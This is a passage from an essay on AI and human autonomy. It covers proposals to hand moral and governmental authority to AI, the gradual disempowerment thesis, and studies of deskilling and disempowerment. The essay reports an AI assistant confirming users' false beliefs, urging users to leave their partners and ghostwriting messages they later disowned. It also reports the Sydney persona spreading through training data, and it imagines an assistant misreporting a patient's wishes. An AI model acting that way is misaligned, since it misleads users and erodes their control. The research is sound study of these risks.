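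One reader on Forethought's newsletter argued that companies and governments would create digital minds in bulk and control how they voted. Bentham's Bulldog answered that AIs under such control would presumably not be virtuous, so he would not want to hand decisions over to them. The reader replied that a company could build virtuous AIs, wait until they had power, and then rewrite them. Bentham's Bulldog's essay suggests some protection, such as requiring models from several rival companies to agree before a plan goes ahead, but anyone able to alter all the models could still get round that requirement.

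It would still be wrong to mistreat digital minds, if they exist. But a society could protect them by law, or limit how many it creates, before deciding whether to let them govern.

### The good, whatever it turns out to be

If machines discovered the moral truth and it was strange, people might not want to follow it. Philosophers distinguish between caring about the good *de re*, meaning particular good things such as a forest or a sister, and caring about it *de dicto*, meaning whatever turns out to be good. An environmentalist who loves forests may not want to give them up even if something else proves more valuable.

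Bentham's Bulldog replies that few people would be in this position, since people who believe in objective moral facts usually care about following them. He also argues that people have reason to do what they would want if they knew more and had thought harder. For example, someone about to drink from a poisoned glass has reason to stop, even if they don't know about the poison.

The poison example is less helpful than it looks. In a critique that one reader posted, an AI pointed out that learning about the poison doesn't change what the drinker wants. She wanted to stay alive all along, and now she knows how. But moral reflection might change what she wants. Someone who loves forests for their own sake would dispute that she has reason to adopt those new aims before she has done that reflection.

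His argument that values will change anyway has a similar weakness. People will probably find their grandchildren's values odd, but the grandchildren will have had the chance to argue with them and with one another. Those arguments don't guarantee better values, but they give people a part in the change that they would not have if a machine worked out the conclusions for them.

### How people would recognise a wiser judge

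Bentham's Bulldog accepts human control with AI advice as a temporary stage, noting that a human working with a computer could once beat a stronger chess computer playing alone. Later, he thinks, letting humans veto the AI's decisions would do harm even if it seemed safer, much as letting a beginner overrule the chess grandmaster Magnus Carlsen would. People would also tend to block the corrections they most needed, because the errors that last longest are often the ones they least want to give up.

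But any beginner can check Carlsen's record, because the rules of chess determine who won, whereas moral questions have no comparable test. Bentham's Bulldog addresses this problem in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a sequel from July 2026, and gives "maybe 60% odds" that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. He argues that evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet they still learned some philosophy, so machines trained to reason well might learn more.

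In one of his plans, human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whatever conclusions they reach, and developers use the grades to train better AIs. Those AIs then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan works only if judges can recognise philosophy better than their own. Forethought's Fin Moorhouse doubts that this kind of repeated self-evaluation would work well enough. A reader of the sequel on Forethought's newsletter asked why anyone should believe that recognising good philosophy is easier than doing it. Small errors could also build up. If each generation independently had a 90% chance of choosing a better successor, the chance of ten correct choices in a row would be about 35%.

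Carl Shulman has proposed another method, which Bentham's Bulldog finds more promising. Developers would build several superintelligences with different styles of reasoning, such as giving more weight to intuitions or preferring simple theories. People would test them on mathematics, science and forecasting, where they can check the answers, and then ask the best performer about ethics. Bentham's Bulldog admits that ethics may depend on having the right moral intuitions to start with, and a system that forecasts well might not have them.

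When another reader pressed this point, he suggested also testing the AIs on philosophical questions where people are already confident of the answer. But that seems to undermine the reason for a handover. Past societies were often confident about their worst mistakes, and a test written by slaveholders would have failed any machine that condemned slavery. Moorhouse and Adelstein also discussed the risk that people will reject moral conclusions they find weird and so lock in something mediocre. But if people accept every weird conclusion, they lose one of their few ways of spotting a broken machine. Agreement among several AIs would help only if they had reached their views independently, which is doubtful for models that learned from much the same text.

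Even if AI never solves ethics, Bentham's Bulldog thinks something like a much-improved Claude would still make more sensible and conscientious decisions than people do. This more modest claim is easier to believe, but he concedes that such a machine would probably miss most of the future's potential value. Without the prospect of those enormous gains, there is less reason to risk a handover that people might not be able to undo. It would make more sense to use the machine as an adviser, and to trust it with particular kinds of decisions as it proves reliable at them.

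### From governments to Ruth

Even if the argument worked for governments, much of it would not apply to Ruth. Her quarrel does not have to be settled in milliseconds, and the fate of galaxies does not depend on it. Most recorded moral errors involve people harming others who had no say, such as slaves and foreigners. Few of Ruth's choices are like that, except what she does about her sister's claim to half the house. The compromise over the solar system also depends on letting people decide matters close to home, and Ruth's own character is clearly one of them.

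Estlund's objection has less force in Ruth's case. She can consent to an adviser as she consents to a doctor, so she could give the assistant authority that a government's AI would lack, since a whole country can hardly consent in that way. She might sensibly give it authority over her money, but its values could still differ from hers.

Her love for her sister is also de re, in that she wants this particular person to be happy and wouldn't be consoled to hear that the same effort could do more good for a stranger. A wiser machine might be right about the stranger and persuade her to give more to charity. If she came to agree over time, the change would be her own. Stefan Torges's November 2026 essay on moral reflection for Forethought is subtitled "AI can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming."

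Bentham's Bulldog wants machines that keep revising their values in response to better arguments. That may be good in a government, but it would be a serious fault in an assistant that looks after Ruth's values once she no longer can. Suppose she is unconscious in hospital and the assistant has concluded, perhaps correctly, that her dread of hospitals was always unreasonable. Her doctor needs to know what Ruth would have chosen, and the assistant would mislead the doctor if it answered with its own improved view instead.

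## The case that the danger lies in institutions that no longer need people

Bentham's Bulldog imagines people choosing to give power to machines that have passed tests and deserve it. Others think people could lose power without anyone choosing that. A pensions ministry might let software send out payments, then decide who qualifies, and eventually set pension rates. Each step would be sensible, but machines would end up running the pension system without anyone having voted for it, and the officials who understood the system might have retired by then.

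*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that if a whole society takes steps like these, its people could permanently lose their influence over it. This could happen even if every machine does exactly what its owner asked. The argument rests on an explanation of why institutions have served people at all.

### Why institutions have served people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence institutions without trying, because institutions need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences to run. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

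In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy and wages about 60% of national income, so the economy consists largely of people making things for other people. People in rich countries have money to spend mostly because somebody needs their work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, and people moved to other jobs. If AI did nearly all mental work better and more cheaply, there might be few jobs to move to. Firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that didn't. Students would also become easier to replace, because they would stop learning skills they expected machines to take over.

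People might still grow richer for a time, through dividends or state payments, but have less and less say in what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, businesses run by machines outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though their country looks wealthy.

States have needed people too. Governments that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator needs police and troops, who can refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. An automated force might never refuse, and with good enough surveillance, a government could stop a protest before it began.

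The argument about culture is more speculative. Customs and beliefs have always spread through people, so a belief that ruined everyone who held it tended to die out with them. Machines that write, recommend and read one another's work could keep such a belief spreading even without people who held it. A small, mostly harmless case began in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became moody and hostile. Users posted the conversations online, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies would adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. On a larger scale, this could produce *value drift*, a change in what a society values that its members did not choose and might not endorse.

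### A treasury that stops needing workers

A hypothetical country that taxes wages and profits at 30% illustrates the argument about states. Over twenty years, machines triple its output but halve its wages. The figures are in billions of pounds a year.

| | Now | In twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Profits | 40 | 270 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 9 |
| Tax on profits | 12 | 81 |
| Total revenue | 30 | 90 |
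| Revenue lost if wages fall by 15% | 2.7 | 1.35 |

Now suppose the country's training colleges cost £2 billion a year, and that closing them would lower wages by 15%. Today, closing them would save the treasury £2 billion but lose it £2.7 billion in tax, so even a minister who cared only about money would keep them open. In twenty years, closing them would lose only £1.35 billion in tax, so the same minister would close them. The country could afford the colleges far more easily than before, but its government would no longer have a financial reason to keep them open.

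Governments care about more than revenue, and a minister might keep the colleges because she thinks education is good for people. But she would no longer have revenue as a reason to keep them, and a less scrupulous successor who cared only about revenue would have no reason left. Political scientists have described something similar in *rentier states*, which rely on income such as oil money instead of taxing their citizens. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people in these countries take less part in politics, and rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

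### How losses spread

Sharing the money out could keep everyone fed, but it would make people more dependent on the state. Suppose the government in the example paid £40 billion a year to people who could no longer earn a living. Citizens, who now pay £18 billion in tax on their wages, would then pay £9 billion and rely on the state for £40 billion. They would lose economic leverage over the government, and it would gain some over them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the economic remedy works only if the state keeps serving people's interests when it has less reason to.

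Other remedies shift the burden in similar ways. A government could regulate what machines publish to protect people from manipulation, but that would give it more control over what voters read about it. Giving voters more direct power over the state would make it more responsive to them, but also more exposed to anyone who could use machines to change their minds.

Losses can also spread because powerful groups use influence in one area to gain it in another. For decades, tobacco companies spent their profits to sway governments and public attitudes to smoking. A company that had replaced its workers could likewise lobby against a tax on machines and advertise the benefits of automation. If it succeeded, it would have more money to spend on both. This is why Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the economy, the state and culture would keep one another in check. The links between them have often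 helped people, but anyone with enough money or authority can use them equally well.

### Tocqueville's shepherd

The fear that people might lose their self-government while living in comfort is much older than computers. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville described a kind of despotism that he thought the old words did not fit. He pictured citizens who had withdrawn into their families and small pleasures, under a vast protective power that looked after their safety, their needs and even their amusements. This power would resemble a parent's authority if it prepared them for adulthood, but it tried to keep them "in perpetual childhood". It rarely forced anyone to act, but it covered society with small, complicated rules until even energetic people stopped trying to do things for themselves.

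Tocqueville did not think elections would cure this dependence, because citizens would leave it just long enough to choose their master and then return to it. He also doubted that people who had given up the habit of governing themselves could choose their rulers well.

Tocqueville thought freedom mattered more in small affairs than in great ones, because people meet small affairs every day and get used to giving way in them. He mainly had shared affairs in mind, such as running a town meeting or an association, where people learn to act together. Ruth doesn't lose that practice by letting her assistant choose her electricity supplier, but she and her neighbours would lose some of it if software took over the committee that runs their library, even if the library improved.

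Tocqueville worried that people would lose the habit of governing themselves. Kulveit and his co-authors worry more that people will lose their leverage over institutions. Tocqueville described citizens who had become "a flock of timid and industrious animals" with the government as their shepherd. A shepherd lives off his flock, but if the animals stopped being worth keeping, he could let them starve without losing anything.

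### Why a kind master is still a master

Tocqueville's protective power made people passive. Even if machines encouraged citizens to think for themselves and almost never interfered with them, the philosopher Philip Pettit would still object. In *Republicanism* (1997), he considers a slave with a kind master who never gives an unwelcome order. Pettit thinks this slave is plainly unfree, because he can do as he likes only as long as his master lets him, and concludes that freedom requires more than the absence of interference. He calls the slave's condition *domination*, which means being subject to a power that can interfere at will, even if it never does.

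In later work, Pettit uses the example of Nora from Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald dotes on her and lets her do nearly anything she wants, but law and custom would support him if he stopped, so she has to keep him happy. Pettit adds that if freedom only meant avoiding interference, people could become freer by flattering whoever had power over them, which seems absurd.

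Citizens under benevolent machines would be in much the same position. They might have excellent hospitals and fair courts, but only because the machines chose to provide them. The machines' kindness would not answer Pettit's complaint, which is about what citizens could do if that kindness ended. It might end if a company changed the software, or if the machines reached a new moral conclusion of the kind Bentham's Bulldog hopes they will keep reaching.

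Pettit doesn't object to all interference. He describes a man who gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells her to return it only at a day's notice. When he begs for a drink and she refuses, she interferes with him, but on his terms, so she doesn't dominate him. A government can be like that friend if its citizens share control over what it does. Pettit thinks this control must not depend on the government's goodwill, and that it rests in the end on the people's readiness to resist. If the government no longer needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, resistance might achieve nothing, and citizens would have control only as long as the machines kept obeying them.

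The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that power over someone reduces their freedom only to the extent that its use is probable. On this view, if a machine were almost certain never to mistreat anyone, people under it would be almost entirely free. This is a fair criticism of Pettit's account of the slave, but nobody could be nearly certain how a machine government would behave over a century, and people who were unsure would want some means of correcting it. Pettit's argument also has a gap. He thinks only an agent, such as a person, a company or a state, can dominate, so his argument applies better to a ministry run by software than to a market that nobody controls any more, even though people might lose just as much influence to the market.

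### Needed but powerless

One objection is that being needed has not always given people influence. Slaveholders needed slaves, and most rulers have needed peasants, but gave neither much say. The Black Death made labour scarce across Europe in the fourteenth century. In England, peasants eventually gained higher wages and their freedom, but in much of eastern Europe landlords later bound them more tightly to the land. So being needed gave people leverage only where they could withhold their work, by leaving or by acting together.

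Modern voters may also have less influence than they think. In a 2014 study of 1,779 US policy questions, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that the majority of citizens generally lost when they disagreed with the rich or with organised interests. Critics reply that middle-income and rich Americans agree on most questions, so the majority often gets what it wants anyway.

Kulveit and colleagues admit that societies which depended on people have still done terrible things to them. They claim only that dependence set a limit, because an economy or army that failed to keep enough people alive and working would eventually collapse. This is much weaker than claiming that institutions have served people well, so it is easier to defend. It also makes the future they describe look worse, because if people had little say even when rulers needed them, they could expect still less once that need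 was gone.

### Votes and shares without work

People might keep their influence without working. Ruth hasn't had a job for years and would gain no leverage by going on strike, but politicians court pensioners because they vote. Norway has drawn a large income from oil for decades, invests much of it for its citizens through a public fund, and remains a democracy. It was already a stable democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that good institutions can survive when a government comes to depend less on its taxpayers.

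These examples are encouraging but limited. Pensioners live among people who work and who expect to be pensioners themselves one day. Norway still needs its teachers, soldiers and taxpayers. Neither case shows what would happen to the vote if nearly everyone were in Ruth's position. Kulveit and colleagues expect that elections might continue while politicians relied on machines for advice and to draft laws, and that citizens would struggle to criticise decisions they could not understand. A government would also lose less by taking rights away from people it did not need.

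Shared ownership might help more. In the worked example, if every citizen had an equal share in the machines, the £270 billion in profits would be theirs, and the treasury would again depend on taxing them. But shares are valuable only to the extent that courts enforce owners' rights, and an owner who cannot understand a company has to trust whoever runs it. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge's comparison with England's landed aristocrats, who owned most of the wealth before the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But that took generations, and many aristocrats stayed rich. Wide ownership would probably slow disempowerment considerably, and it would be easier to arrange while most people still had the leverage to demand it.

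### Institutions that were already weak

Another objection accepts that people are losing influence but disputes the cause. If institutions had already stopped listening to people, or had lost the ability to plan, handing work to machines might be a symptom. Some of the decline certainly came before chatbots, which became popular only at the end of 2022. According to the US National Center for Education Statistics, the share of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023, and chatbots can hardly explain much of that rise.

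*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a loop that begins when governments attend to visible crises and neglect slow problems. Analysts who could have foreseen those problems are busy with emergencies, or leave. With fewer capable people, officials rely more on machines, so the remaining staff get less practice and human judgement looks slower and worse. People still vote and parliaments still pass budgets, but nobody is left who could challenge a machine's recommendation.

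In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls below the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if governments introduce standard safeguards such as ways to contest decisions. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions and are not much use as a forecast. The loop itself is plausible, and it implies that a country with weak institutions would start further along it. Such a country would need to train and keep people who could do the work, as well as limit what machines may do.

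### What 272 experts expected

No one can directly measure how likely any of this is, but researchers have asked experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

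The experts considered 24 risks, including "loss of human agency and autonomy". The study defined this as people delegating key decisions to AI, or AI making decisions that reduce human control, so that people may feel disempowered, become less able to shape a fulfilling life, or grow mentally weaker. Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, which for this one was 127 people. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophe, meant harm such as more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or a global collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming governments and companies carried on as they were, and once assuming practical, affordable safeguards.

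Loss of human agency was not among the five risks with the highest average severity. With new safeguards, the panel gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Five had more than a 10% chance, but loss of agency was not one of those either, so its figure lies between 5% and 10%. The experts were more worried about a related risk, the concentration of power and wealth among those who control AI, which they gave an 18% chance of catastrophe without new safeguards and 11% with them.

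These figures don't support the view that gradual disempowerment is the greatest danger from AI, at least before 2030. But a five-year limit is better suited to judging the risk of cyberattacks than of a process that might take decades, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their scale may make sudden harms easier to picture than gradual social change. Their definition also groups a person who can no longer think for herself with a public that has lost control of its government. The percentages may also all be too high, because people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do.

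The experts' comments help explain the ratings. One put the chance of catastrophe from lost agency at 10%, or 5% with safeguards, reasoning that cheap controls seldom address gradual disempowerment. Another expected the problem to get little attention over the next five years, although people might still be able to prevent the worst outcomes during that time. This expert feared that people would come to rely so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that they could not "just turn it off" when something went wrong.

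### Keeping the ability to take over

Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment. They suggest measuring it first, for example by tracking how many major company decisions AI makes and how complex laws have become. Governments could also require human oversight of critical decisions and tax AI revenue to support human work. But such rules would cost money, so companies would have a reason to evade them, and a country that adopted them alone might fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps.

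Sahoo would accept some inefficiency to keep people making certain important decisions themselves, even if machines made them faster. A society that never deliberates loses the ability to do so. This is Mill's argument about practice, applied to governments. The pensions ministry could keep its software but also retain enough trained staff to run the system by hand for a month, and have them do so every few years. If they could no longer manage it, parliament would know that it had lost the power to take the work back, even if the software was running well.

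## Does relying on AI weaken a person's own judgement?

It is harder to check whether an assistant has weakened Ruth's judgement than whether the pensions ministry's staff have kept their skills. If Mill was right that judgement improves only with use, people who let an AI decide for them should gradually get worse at judging for themselves. Researchers have begun to look for this effect, but mostly in subjects such as mathematics, programming and medical scans, where they can mark an answer right or wrong. They have done much less research on decisions about how to live.

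### Failures without warning

*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes two ways AI advice could reduce people's autonomy in a particular area of life or work. It could make them less competent in that area, or change what they value without their noticing.

Competence can suffer from the first day, because AI systems rarely show when they are failing. Someone who picks up a cracked shovel can see that it is broken, and a radiologist who sees that a patient has stopped holding their breath can pause the MRI scan. But an AI system can be badly wrong and still report high confidence. Its users have only a general idea of how reliable it is, so they can't tell when to follow it. Some ignore good advice and others accept mistakes. Buijsman and colleagues see this as damage to *metacognition*, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. People who feel sure when they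 ought to have doubts can no longer tell whether their decisions serve their values.

Explaining an AI's answers to users has not helped much so far. Buijsman and colleagues review tests in which users who saw an AI's reasons were no better at spotting its wrong answers. They are more hopeful about warnings, for example when a case looks unlike anything in the system's training data.

*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) reports an experiment showing how easily people who have already made up their minds can miss a mistake. The 360 participants worked through a fictional investment, decided to pull out, and asked an AI assistant for a cancellation letter. The assistant gave 60 of them a letter that only suspended the investment. Three-quarters of this group sent it, including 11 people who still gave cancellation as their final intention. The assistant's replies were scripted and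 the company was fictional, so people may have read less carefully than they would with their own savings. Still, Ruth signs most of her letters after a glance, and she would probably miss a change like that too.

Competence can also decline slowly as people stop practising. In one study that Buijsman and colleagues cite, finance professionals who relied more on AI reported knowing less about their customers and about how to do the work without it. In another, auditors who had mostly worked with support software did worse at audit tasks than equally experienced colleagues. Doctors have reported less confidence in their own diagnoses. These losses can reinforce each other, since people who lose skill and confidence are worse at noticing the system's errors and slower to overrule it.

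Buijsman and colleagues accept that a programmer who forgets how to code without AI may be no worse off if she writes better code with it. They worry more about people losing the ability to make decisions or losing control over their own values.

### Values that change unnoticed

One piece of evidence about AI's effect on values is a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. Participants wrote posts about whether social media is good for society, helped by a writing assistant that the researchers had biased towards one side. People who used it were more likely than a control group to argue for that side, and to agree with it when later asked for their own opinion. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought, compared with 30% when it didn't.

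Buijsman and colleagues argue that people can judge whether a new value fits who they are only if they can notice that it is new. They also think lost values are harder to recover than lost skills. A person who has lost a skill usually finds out when she tries to use it, and may recover it by working without AI. But someone who comes to care less about keeping promises will be less bothered when she breaks one, so she has less reason to suspect that anything has changed.

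People can pick up habits of judgement from AI. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which 86 medical students practised a diagnostic task. One group practised without AI, while the other had AI advice that was mostly right but always wrong about one type of difficult case. When the students later worked alone, the AI group got 26% of these cases wrong, compared with 1% for the control group. They also leaned the same way on ambiguous cases they had never seen before, choosing the AI's category 76% of the time, compared with 39% for the control group. On the cases where the AI had been right, they did slightly better than the control group.

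This is good evidence that people can absorb a machine's mistakes and repeat them later, but weaker evidence that machines change what people care about. An opinion about social media, measured just after someone has written about it, is very different from a loyalty that Ruth has held for sixty years. A value can also be authentic even if the person didn't notice what influenced it, as with values learned from parents. It would help if Ruth could find out later what had influenced her. If the assistant kept a record of its advice, her daughter could compare it with what Ruth used to write about promises and ask Ruth which she believes.

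### What 1.5 million conversations show

The largest study of people asking AI for this sort of advice is *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had one AI model filter out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rate the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales. More than 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of human ratings, a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

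The researchers call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about a situation are false, her value judgements are not truly her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A person's real values are rarely clear from a conversation, so the researchers mainly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to one of these results. They also looked for signs that disempowerment had occurred, such as a user expressing regret. The rates for severe value-judgement and action distortion below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

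| Kind of distortion | In the forest example | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI convinces her that the forest is only scrubland | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | She adopts the AI's view that the economy should come first | About 1 in 2,100 | None detected |
| Action | The AI drafts a public comment that misstates her view, and she sends it | About 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

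The last column covers conversations with moderate or severe potential. Severe cases were rare, but at a rate of 0.076%, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 of them.

The overall rates are low partly because people use Claude so much for software and other technical work, where the risk is small. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. Ruth's questions about her sister fall under relationships and lifestyle, the riskiest group.

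In the worst conversations about beliefs, Claude told people that their theories about being followed were "CONFIRMED". In conversations about values, it declared partners toxic or narcissistic and told users to leave them. In conversations about actions, it wrote series of romantic messages, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before replying. Some users who had sent messages like these came back upset and said "it wasn't me". But users had usually asked for this help, and they rarely argued with it. Anthropic describes people "voluntarily ceding" their agency, "and Claude obliging rather than redirecting".

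In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential also got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three kinds. Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted on a message or a value judgement that wasn't really theirs. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. A company that trained its models to please users in the moment might therefore make the problem worse. The researchers tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and found that its scores neither encouraged nor discouraged such answers much.

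### Why transcripts cannot show weaker judgement

None of this shows that anyone's judgement got worse. A transcript of Ruth's conversation one evening would record only what she asked and how the assistant replied. We couldn't tell from it whether she could have thought the quarrel through alone a year earlier, or whether she could still do so a month later. We also wouldn't know what she did after the conversation, and she might have rejected the advice by morning.

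Without the users' history, the study could understate or overstate the harm. The researchers could count a bad result only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation, so they think their figures are probably too low. They found no actual distortion of value judgements, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because someone who hadn't noticed her values changing wouldn't report it. Conversations with vulnerable or dependent users had higher disempowerment potential, but the chatbot may not have caused their difficulties, since people often turn to one because they are already struggling. Moderate and severe potential also became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, and different people may have started leaving ratings.

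They also separate disempowerment from deskilling. A sailor who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill, but she still gets where she wants to go. The person with the forest might be able to write her own comment and still send one that misrepresents her because she was in a hurry. They treat deference the same way. Children defer to their parents, and some adults choose to live under someone else's authority. Neither is disempowering unless it leads to false beliefs, borrowed values or actions that don't fit the person's own values.

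These distinctions seem right, but they mean that the study measures whether a person's beliefs, values and actions went astray, not whether her judgement weakened. Mill and Vallor were worried about her abilities. The two concerns overlap when a person loses a skill she needs in order to see what is going on, work out what matters to her, or act on it. For Ruth, finding the words for an apology may be such a skill.

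### People who feel more capable

Daily users often say that AI has made them more capable. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. Participants kept video diaries, and researchers interviewed them for about two hours in their homes and offices. They most often reported feeling more able to shape their own lives.

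Rhonda, a business owner in her thirties, said a chatbot had helped her recognise the signs of spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. She felt she had gone from fulfilling 60% of her potential to more than 80%. Ten hours before a meeting with investors, the chatbot failed to produce a presentation it had promised her. She made it herself and kept using the chatbot. Koh, whose son has autism, had not known what to ask the clinicians. With AI, Koh could test how much they knew. If these accounts are accurate, AI helped both of them judge better.

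Many participants still worried about losing abilities. Travis, who used AI to analyse data at work, had recently caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot for a simple sum, and told himself, "You're getting dumb." Lila, who had doubted herself long before she used AI, got stuck repeatedly revising work emails with ChatGPT and came to assume that its writing would always be better than hers. People who trusted their own judgement were quicker to give up on a chatbot that wasn't helping.

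People with the least stable lives gained the most. Angela had several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her family and friends. She called her chatbot her "big sister" and credited it with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. The Claude study might have rated her as vulnerable and attached, both of which were associated with higher disempowerment potential. The chatbot may have helped her make some good decisions and also left her less able to make later ones without it. We can't judge this from her satisfaction, because people in the Claude study also approved of conversations that were misleading them.

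Beacock and colleagues recruited daily users, so their sample leaves out people who had tried chatbots and given them up. Google paid for the research and employs several of the researchers, although they acknowledge that some of the gains could be illusory or short-lived. Still, the study shows that a theory of dependence has to explain why so many people feel the opposite. One explanation is that they really are more capable while they have the chatbot. Researchers have to take it away to find out what these people could do without it.

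### Skills after the AI is gone

Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better with AI help, but when they worked alone afterwards, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Liu suggests that AI leads people to expect immediate answers, so they get less experience of struggling with a problem. The help was brief and the tests came straight afterwards, so the trials don't show what happens after a year of use.

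Relying on AI can also impair learning. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library, though the effect seemed to depend on how they used the AI. The trial was small, with 52 participants according to *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction.

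The results of a well-known experiment in high-school mathematics now look less clear. Bastani and colleagues reported in 2025 that students who practised with an unrestricted chatbot did better during practice but worse on the exam that followed. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the results using methods better suited to data from 44 classrooms. They estimated that the chatbot raised practice scores by about 14 points on a 100-point scale and lowered exam scores by about 5. The margin of error for the exam ran from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 1.5, so the chatbot may have done no harm. A version designed to tutor students raised practice scores by 36 points, with no detectable effect on the exam. Students took the exam within minutes of practising, so the experiment provides little evidence about lasting skill.

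The study that worries doctors most, by Budzyń and colleagues, looked at colonoscopies at four centres in Poland that introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the system arrived. In the three months after, that rate was 22.4% for the colonoscopies they did without AI. The review's search found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill.

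*Brainrot* treats this as showing that AI made the doctors worse, which is more than the study can prove. Once the system was in use, chance decided which patients had AI, so the doctors weren't keeping the easy cases for themselves. But the before-and-after comparison was not randomised, and the patients or the season could have changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against blaming AI alone. According to The Hospitalist, the fall was larger in centres that started with higher detection rates, which surprised the researchers. This may mean that even very good doctors can lose skill. It may also be partly luck, because a centre that has an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three, with or without AI.

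Some evidence suggests that AI can instead improve people's judgement. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies, although the study compared only six doctors. In an experiment by Corbett and Tangen, 375 people who firmly believed something false about psychology had one of several kinds of lesson. Afterwards, belief was 37 points lower on a 100-point scale among those who discussed their mistake with an AI than among those who chatted with an AI about something else. Two months later, the gap was still 21 points. Talking to an AI can evidently make people's beliefs more accurate for months, so it could probably also leave them with false ones.

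The trials make it likely that getting answers from AI can reduce how much people learn from a task and how hard they try at the next one. It is much less certain that people lose skills they already had.

### Dependence that people can govern

A bad result after someone loses AI help doesn't prove that the help did any damage. Most people would do worse at arithmetic without a calculator, including people who had never used one. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues therefore compare two people working alone, one who has been using AI and one who has not:

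*Lasting effect of AI use = score alone after using AI − score alone after not using it*

Suppose an official at the pensions ministry has worked with AI for a year. She gets 95 cases out of 100 right with it, and 70 when the system is down. The 25-point drop shows how much she depends on it. To find out whether it has changed her own judgement, we need to compare her with a colleague who started out equally good and spent the same year working without it. If the colleague now gets 85 right, using AI has lowered the official's unaided score by 15 points. If the colleague also gets 70, it has made no difference. If the colleague gets 60, the official has learned something from using AI.

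Relying on AI can be compared with not using it at all or with using it differently, such as deciding first and asking for advice afterwards. The size of the effect can also change because the comparison group changes. When the gap between groups shrank in Corbett and Tangen's experiment, over half of the change seems to have come from people in the comparison group becoming more accurate, even though nobody had corrected them.

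Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues propose *governable dependence* rather than maximum independence. Dependence is governable when people can observe how far they depend on the system, the dependence suits their role, and they keep or develop the abilities they still need. For example, an official who must hear appeals against the software has to be able to judge a case herself. Otherwise, she may sign off every decision without protecting anyone.

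Ruth's dependence on pill reminders easily meets this standard, because her daughter can see whether she takes the pills and Ruth doesn't need to be good at remembering them. Her letters no longer meet it, because she has stopped reading them and nobody has noticed. As a sister, she also has to keep thinking about the quarrel for herself.

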